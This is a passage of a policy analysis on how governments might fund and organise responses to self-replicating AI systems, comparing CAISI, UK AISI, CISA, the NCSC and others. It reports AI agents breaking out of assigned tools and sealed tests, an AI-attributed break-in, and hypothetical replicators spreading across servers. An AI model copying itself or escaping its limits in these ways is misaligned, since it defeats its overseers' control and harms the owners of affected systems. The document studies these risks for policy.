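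However, the comparison is biased toward Britain because early December comes soon after its Budget and before the other two governments had a comparable opportunity. The gap could be much smaller by the summer of 2027, when Australia will have published a full budget and Congress may have settled the 2027 bills. Budget timing probably explains why Britain moved first, but it is weak evidence of which government will have increased its spending most.

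The size of the existing institutes may also have mattered. Britain's already had dozens of projects and an established place in government, which makes a large increase easier to spend and to justify. Australia's was new and had less than £4 million a year. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of size from that of timing.

The biggest problem with crediting the incidents for increases in US funding is that increases had already been proposed. If Congress gave CAISI the full $27 million in March 2027, its budget would have almost tripled since the Hugging Face attack, but the White House had requested the full amount before the attack. If Congress provided $40 million instead, $13 million would go beyond the April request, and the incidents would be one possible reason.

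The April request is an imperfect baseline, though, because Congress often ignores presidents' budgets. In the 2026 agreement, it rejected most of the administration's proposed science cuts. Without the incidents, Congress might have left CAISI at $10 million. In that case, the incidents would have helped secure even the $27 million that the administration had requested.

The midterm elections make later American decisions harder to interpret, though they came too late to have influenced the British announcement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants a stopgap that lasts into 2027 so that the new majority has more influence over the final bills. If those bills raise CAISI's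 funding, the change of majority will be as plausible a cause as the break-ins, and so will voters' anger about data centers.

The specific items Congress funds could help distinguish between these explanations. The White House had already requested money for ordinary model evaluations, so a new budget line for investigating incidents, or for studying how agents get out of sealed tests, would be stronger evidence that the summer's events influenced spending than a larger total would. No such line had become law by early December.

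The incidents seem to have affected oversight more clearly than spending. In November, Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties. When an AI system malfunctions, caucus members plan to ask contacts in industry and the intelligence services about the cause and to inform the congressional response. Trahan was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand its reporting requirements, and Democrats planned to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. These measures may appeal to Congress partly because they cost it very little.

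### What a replicator would add

CAISI's supporters in Congress already have a funding figure, an agency to receive the money and a bill that passed its committee unanimously. They had all of these in July 2026 too, but the House was about to go into recess. If a security company confirmed in January 2027 that an AI system had copied itself onto several hundred servers, a new majority would probably still be negotiating the 2027 spending bills and could raise CAISI's funding in one of them. If the same discovery came in August, Congress would be in recess and the fiscal year would be close to ending.

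The replicator would account for only part of the budget increase that followed it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a replicator CAISI has a 15 percent chance of receiving $100 million in its next full-year budget and otherwise gets $27 million. If a replicator raised that chance to 35 percent, it would add about $15 million on average (0.20 × $73 million). If CAISI then received the $100 million, many people would credit the replicator with the whole $73 million increase, even though there was a 15 percent chance of it without the replicator.

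In Britain, the October package may have reduced how much extra funding a self-replicating AI could unlock in the short term. UK AISI could respond by moving some of its new money to work on replication, which it has studied since it built *RepliBench*. If asked for more, the Treasury could reasonably point to the £120 million it had just pledged. Replication research might then grow quickly while the institute's total budget stayed the same. The Treasury would find that response much harder to defend if a replicator caused serious damage.

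Australia has more room to increase funding, because its institute is small and the new regulator has no published budget. A quarter of the British institute's earlier annual funding would be A$30 million a year, four times the Australian institute's present average. A replicator that appeared while ministers were drafting the 2027 bill could influence the regulator's powers and size.

Government spending would also depend on whether a company could be held responsible for the replicator. In 2026, legislators could blame OpenAI or Anthropic, summon their executives and require them to report the next incident. Those remedies cost the public little because they put most of the work on companies that can afford it. If somebody launched an open-weight model that kept copying itself, there might be no company to summon and nobody with logs to search. Governments would then have to rely more on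 their own researchers and investigators, so they may spend more than the modest American response to the break-ins suggests.

But the break-ins were also easier to use as an argument for funding than such a replicator would be. OpenAI told Congress and the public that its own model was responsible, and within a day a Republican legislator was using the admission to argue for more money. Even so, CAISI had no additional money 135 days later. Supporters of a research program on replication might have to make their case while experts were still arguing about whether the software on the infected servers was an AI.

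## Which agencies would receive the money

If experts still disagreed about whether an AI was responsible, legislators would have to choose an agency before they knew what kind of problem they had. Their choice would largely determine whether the money paid for research. A cybersecurity agency would use it to find and remove the copies, an AI institute would test which models can replicate, and a science funder would give grants to universities.

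### The candidates

| Agency | Main job | Approximate budget | Existing work closest to replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA (US) | Protects civilian federal networks and advises infrastructure operators | $2.9 billion in fiscal 2023; the White House sought a cut of almost $500 million for fiscal 2026 | Finding intruders and warning victims |
| National Cyber Security Centre, NCSC (UK) | Advises organizations and helps them handle serious attacks | Part of the intelligence budget | The same, plus advice on AI-driven attacks |
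| CAISI (US) | Tests advanced AI models | $10 million; $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 | Tests of AI agents |
| UK AISI | Tests advanced AI models and funds safety research | £63 million a year before the 2026 Budget | *RepliBench* and grants for alignment research |
| DARPA (US) | Funds risky research for the Pentagon | $4 billion to $5 billion a year | Tests of attacks on military AI |
| IARPA (US) | Funds research for the intelligence agencies | Classified | Detection of hidden triggers in AI models |
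| National Science Foundation, NSF (US) | Funds university research | $8.75 billion in fiscal 2026 | Past grants for safe machine learning |
| Department of Energy's Office of Science (US) | Runs national laboratories and supercomputers | $8.4 billion in fiscal 2026 | Computing power for large experiments |
| UK Research and Innovation, UKRI | Funds university and industrial research | £38.6 billion over four years from April 2026 | Safety grants with UK AISI |

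An extra $50 million a year would make CAISI's budget six times as large. It would add about 2 percent to CISA's and 0.6 percent to NSF's. CAISI might not be able to hire fast enough to use the money well, while the larger agencies could spend it on existing programs unless Congress specified its purpose.

The White House request for CAISI would add about $16 million and 34 positions, or nearly $500,000 per position once computers and contracts are included. At that ratio, raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to the $100 million that some House members want would mean recruiting about 190 people with skills for which private laboratories pay far more.

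CISA has contracts, procedures and contacts across the country, but its workforce fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025. New money might first go toward replacing the people who left. That would be a reasonable use of emergency funds, but it wouldn't create a research program.

The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. It handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, twice as many as the year before, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. It would therefore be an obvious place to report infected servers.

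UK AISI is the strongest candidate for research on replication itself, because it already has tests and grant programs. Its Alignment Project started in 2025 with £15 million from public and private backers and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. But the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining the newest American models, and UK AISI resumed such tests only in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. CAISI has less money but is less exposed to such restrictions.

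DARPA gives about 100 program managers unusual freedom to choose and end projects. Its SABER program develops ways to attack military AI systems to find their weaknesses. IARPA's TrojAI program studied how to detect a hidden trigger that makes a trained model misbehave. Either agency could adapt this work to replicators, though neither program set out to stop an AI from copying itself.

NSF has paid for safety research more directly. Its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, announced in 2023, offered $20 million, part of it from a philanthropic foundation, for research on machine-learning systems that remain safe in unfamiliar conditions. NSF often takes about six months to decide on a proposal, so researchers funded by a new program would probably have to study the first outbreak after it ended.

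### What steers the choice in Washington

How officials first described a replicator in public would give some agencies an advantage in getting the money. If they called it malware, CISA would be the natural recipient. If they called it a safety failure at an AI company, legislators would think of CAISI. If they called it a foreign attack, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would have a stronger case. The same event could fit more than one of these descriptions.

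Bills before Congress would assign responsibility to different departments. The AI Kill Switch Act would give its powers to the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA. The FRONTIER Act, which would make developers report safety incidents, would give the main role to the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill for an advanced-AI testing program at the Department of Energy.

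During an outbreak, a shutdown order to the company hosting a model could disable an agent-file replicator in minutes, while incident reports would help CAISI learn why a hosted model had misbehaved. Neither shutdown orders nor incident reports would do much about an open-weight model running on hijacked machines.

Passing any of these bills would still leave the agency waiting for an appropriation. Congress divides the annual spending bills among subcommittees, each of which works within a fixed total:

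- The subcommittee for homeland security funds CISA alongside border agencies, the Coast Guard and disaster relief.
- The subcommittee for commerce, justice and science funds CAISI and NSF alongside NASA and the FBI.
- The subcommittee for energy and water funds the Department of Energy's laboratories alongside dams and nuclear weapons.
- The defense subcommittee funds DARPA and most intelligence work.

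A subcommittee chair who wanted more money for CAISI couldn't take it from CISA, because another subcommittee controls CISA's budget. The chair would have to take it from NASA, NSF or something else in the same bill, or persuade the leaders of the full committee to change how much each subcommittee gets. CAISI and NSF would therefore compete for money even if the same coalition of scientists supported both.

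The size of the bill matters too. The fiscal 2026 bill for commerce, justice and science came to about $78 billion, so $50 million was about 0.06 percent of it. The defense bill was more than ten times as large, so a DARPA research project would be easier to fit into it, and members of both parties have strong reasons to pass it. DARPA could therefore receive money even if most of the experts preferred CAISI.

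Congress also passes a separate defense policy law every year, usually in December, and members attach unrelated proposals to it because they expect it to pass. A program on replicators could become law this way within weeks. But the law would only authorize the program, and the appropriators would still have to fund it.

An emergency bill would probably favor CISA, which would have victims to help immediately. Supporters of research would then need another chance at funding later, or a provision in the first bill that reserved part of the money for research.

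### How Britain divided its package

The British government, for example, funded several kinds of agency at once in its Budget of October 28, 2026. Four days earlier, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed four security items: UK AISI, biosecurity, a National Cyber Shield and a center for finding vulnerabilities. Professional Security (2026) reports that the Budget added a fifth, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit "to investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents".

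| Item | Amount | Share of the five | What it will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | 36% | A £100 million laboratory, plus £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| UK AISI | £120 million | 26% | Testing, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | 15% | AI tools that find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
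| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 13% | AI agents that defend networks, including a £25 million fund for British companies |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | 9% | Investigating and responding to incidents involving rogue agents |
| Total | £455 million | 100% (rounded) | |

Adding up every figure in the news reports would count some money twice. The £165 million for biosecurity includes the £100 million laboratory, and the £60 million Shield includes the £25 million company fund. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, but these credits are not public money and the laboratory can't pay salaries with them.

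Professional Security also reports £154 million for strengthening cyber defenses. The Shield and the vulnerability center together cost £130 million, the same figure that Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports for new cyber-defense initiatives. If the £154 million includes both, the remaining £24 million can't fully cover the £40 million unit. That remainder may include money for a new cybersecurity training center in Manchester, which the Treasury announced without a price.

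*Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, reports more than £415 million for AI security and more than £700 million for the whole AI package. The security, industrial and growth items it lists add up to just over £700 million without a separate £154 million, so the £154 million very probably overlaps with the money for the Shield and the vulnerability center.

It is unclear whether the unit's £40 million is new money, because techUK doesn't list the unit. If it is new, the five items cost £455 million, or £479 million with the leftover £24 million. If the government took it from one of the other four items, the five cost £415 million. The best estimate is £455 million, because Professional Security lists the unit as a separate item.

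10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives yet another total, £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The £479 million figure may be close to this only by coincidence, because it includes biosecurity, which the prime minister's office doesn't mention. Without biosecurity, the known items come to £314 million, so another £186 million would have to come from measures for schools, hospitals and councils, or from something else.

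Biosecurity was the largest item. Of the remaining £290 million, UK AISI received 41 percent, the Shield and the vulnerability center together received 45 percent, and the new unit received 14 percent. A British minister responding to a replicator could use any of the last four. The new unit fits best, since an AI copying itself without permission would be a rogue agentic incident by almost any definition.

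### Plans that existed before the money

Several recipients had made their case well before the Budget. Security minister Dan Jarvis announced the Cyber Shield in April 2026, six months before the Treasury gave it £60 million for a first phase. By late May, GCHQ had developed a blueprint for a national defense system that uses AI agents, according to a lecture by its director quoted in SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026). The cybersecurity agencies therefore already had plans when the Treasury was looking for ways to make Britain safer from AI.

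UK AISI had support from outside government. techUK had asked for a larger institute in its Budget submission and called the £120 million "a welcome win". The 2025 Spending Review had already given the institute a long-term settlement of £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Over four years, that would be £60 million a year, close to the existing budget in the table of candidates. The new £120 million would increase that settlement by half.

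The National Agentic Security Unit had less preparation, but related work had begun before it was funded. On October 12, the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the NCSC and UK AISI were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments normally prepare for. The Budget funded the unit 16 days later.

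The press release came out hours before Anthropic's warning about self-replicating models, so officials were already working on misbehaving agents when the warning came. If a self-replicating model appeared now, the unit could ask to expand instead of having to argue that Britain needed such a unit.

The government can also add money quickly to existing schemes. In April, it promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience through programs that the science department and the NCSC already ran, according to *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK government* (2026). It had earlier committed more than £210 million to a plan, led by a Government Cyber Unit, to protect its own computers, according to a statement on the UK Parliament website. Neither scheme is for research on AI behavior, but both would be convenient places to send more money if an AI infected government machines.

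British departments compete for the Treasury's money, although ministers do not have to win over separate subcommittees as American legislators do. The next major contest will be the spending review planned for 2027, when several longer-term decisions are due, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026). If a replicator were discovered a few months before that review, UK AISI and the NCSC would have time to submit rival proposals.

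### How much could pay for alignment research

Much of the British package could count as research in a broad sense. UK AISI, the biosecurity laboratory and the fund for cybersecurity companies together have £245 million, or 54 percent of the total for the five items. But the laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats and the companies will use it to defend networks, and neither has to study why an AI might spread against its developer's wishes.

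Most of the money that could go to alignment research is in the £120 million for UK AISI, and the government has published no breakdown. The institute could spend it on alignment, on testing new models, or on AI control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. The £27 million Alignment Project equalled 11 percent of the institute's £240 million settlement, though some of the project's money came from private backers and the institute also has its own researchers.

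The possible range is wide:

| Share of the new UK AISI money spent on alignment and control | Amount | Share of the £455 million package |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | £12 million | 3% |
| 25 percent | £30 million | 7% |
| 50 percent | £60 million | 13% |

The middle figure, £30 million, is a reasonable guess, since the Treasury mentions testing and standards as well as research. Over three years, it would provide £10 million a year, enough for about 67 researchers if each cost £150,000 a year with computing and overhead. That would be a large increase for a small field, even though 93 percent of the package would go to other things.

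Some money from outside the five items could help. The Treasury added £60 million to a scheme that buys research and development from British companies. techUK puts the new money at £80 million, possibly because the two figures cover slightly different periods or funds. The scheme covers AI security and assurance, which means checking that a system does what its maker claims, but it also covers health and social care, so only part of either sum will go to AI safety. techUK complains that the government's plan for a market of independent AI checkers still has no budget line of its own.

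If an American package of $500 million followed the British range, between $13 million and $66 million would go to alignment and control. These figures are only an illustration, because the United States has no institute as large as Britain's to receive the money. A package written mainly for CISA could easily contain nothing for alignment.

### Paying for containment or for causes

Supporters of cybersecurity agencies can argue that the basic defenses against a replicator already exist. In its 2026 annual review, the NCSC concluded that most successful attacks still use familiar weaknesses, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). The review covered 337 incidents, and the agency observed no use of AI by attackers that had created a new class of attack. An old server with a known flaw needs the same repair whether the attacker is a person, an ordinary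 worm or a replicator.

Faster repairs could also stop a replicator without anyone understanding the model. In an invented example, each copy makes an average of 1.5 more before somebody deletes it, so the number grows. If responders cut each copy's survival time by 40 percent and the copying rate stays the same, each copy will make only 0.9 more on average. An outbreak of 1,000 copies would then shrink, involving about 10,000 copies in total. Cutting the average to 0.5 would reduce the total to about 2,000.

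One objection is that this money would go toward containing the spread without funding research into its cause. If training had taught a model to seek more computing power, patching the servers it captured would not change what it had learned. Its developer might release another model with the same tendency, and the cleanup would start again. OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack showed how training had rewarded agents for breaking out of their assigned tools, and network defenders would not normally investigate a model's training.

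Defenders of containment reply that hospitals and power companies can't wait for the answer. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled a large attack that had just hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Part of the rise may come from victims looking harder for AI, but the NCSC would still have to respond to those reports.

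Containment should come first while copies are spreading, but that doesn't justify giving all the money to cybersecurity agencies. Recent UK AISI tests suggest that basic defenses may protect less in future. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no route that the testers had deliberately left open. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

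The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team. But the earlier replication experiments were somewhat reassuring because their targets were easy to enter, and this result weakens that reassurance. The institute built its harder networks in consultation with the NCSC, so the two agencies already combine research with defense to some extent.

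One limit of alignment research is that making models faithful to their users' wishes would not stop users from launching replicators on purpose. If 8 of every 10 replicators were launched deliberately (an invented figure), perfectly faithful models would prevent at most the other 2. They might even make the deliberate ones more reliable, because a faithful model would obey a criminal who told it to spread.

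Research on causes therefore has to cover more than a model's own goals. One useful project would be to find safeguards that remain in an open-weight model after retraining. Another would be to measure how much hardware a self-copying system needs, so that defenders know which machines to watch first. Both projects involve alignment and cybersecurity, so an agency that funds only one of those fields might not support them.

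AI institutes are the public bodies best placed to study such questions, because they can test closed models and compare them over time. But they don't run the networks where a replicator would spread. CISA and the NCSC would have the infected machines and the victims' reports. If the two agencies didn't share that evidence, the institutes would have to study a laboratory imitation while the real copies were disappearing.

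### Defense laboratories and universities

DARPA could start work sooner than a university funder and take on projects that might fail. It can also pay for practical work, as it did when it funded CERT after the Morris worm. A program manager who wanted to study replicators could build a large closed test network, hire several competing teams and stop paying the ones that failed.

The case against giving the money to DARPA and IARPA depends on what they would do with the results. Pentagon researchers have reason to study how a self-copying AI could disable an enemy's network, as well as how to stop such an AI. Classification could prevent hospitals, foreign governments and most academics from learning what the researchers found. Those drawbacks might be acceptable if the AI came from a hostile state, but they would be hard to justify if it were an agent that a careless owner had forgotten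 about.

Universities can publish openly and keep working on a problem for years after ministers lose interest. The Toronto worm came from a mainly academic group using a model that fits on one GPU, so useful experiments on self-replication don't require an AI company's resources. A $50 million program could fund 50 grants of $1 million, enough for several independent groups to repeat one another's tests.

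NSF and UKRI are less suitable if the research needs a company's secret training records or urgent access to a hospital whose computers are infected. They could share the work with the institutes, as UKRI has done with UK AISI on safety grants. The institute would provide access to models and choose the most pressing questions, and the science funder would manage grants and outside review. The Department of Energy could provide computing time in a similar arrangement.

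The best division would give cybersecurity agencies most of the emergency money and AI institutes a separate research budget, some of which they would pass on to universities. If Congress instead gave CISA $500 million with permission to spend some on research, the agency could legally spend all of it on cleanup.

Britain's £40 million unit could connect the two kinds of work, since its job includes both investigation and response. Technicians restoring a hospital's computers will want to erase everything the AI system left on them. If the unit required them to save one working copy and its logs first, which would take only a few hard drives, researchers at UK AISI would have a replicator to study.
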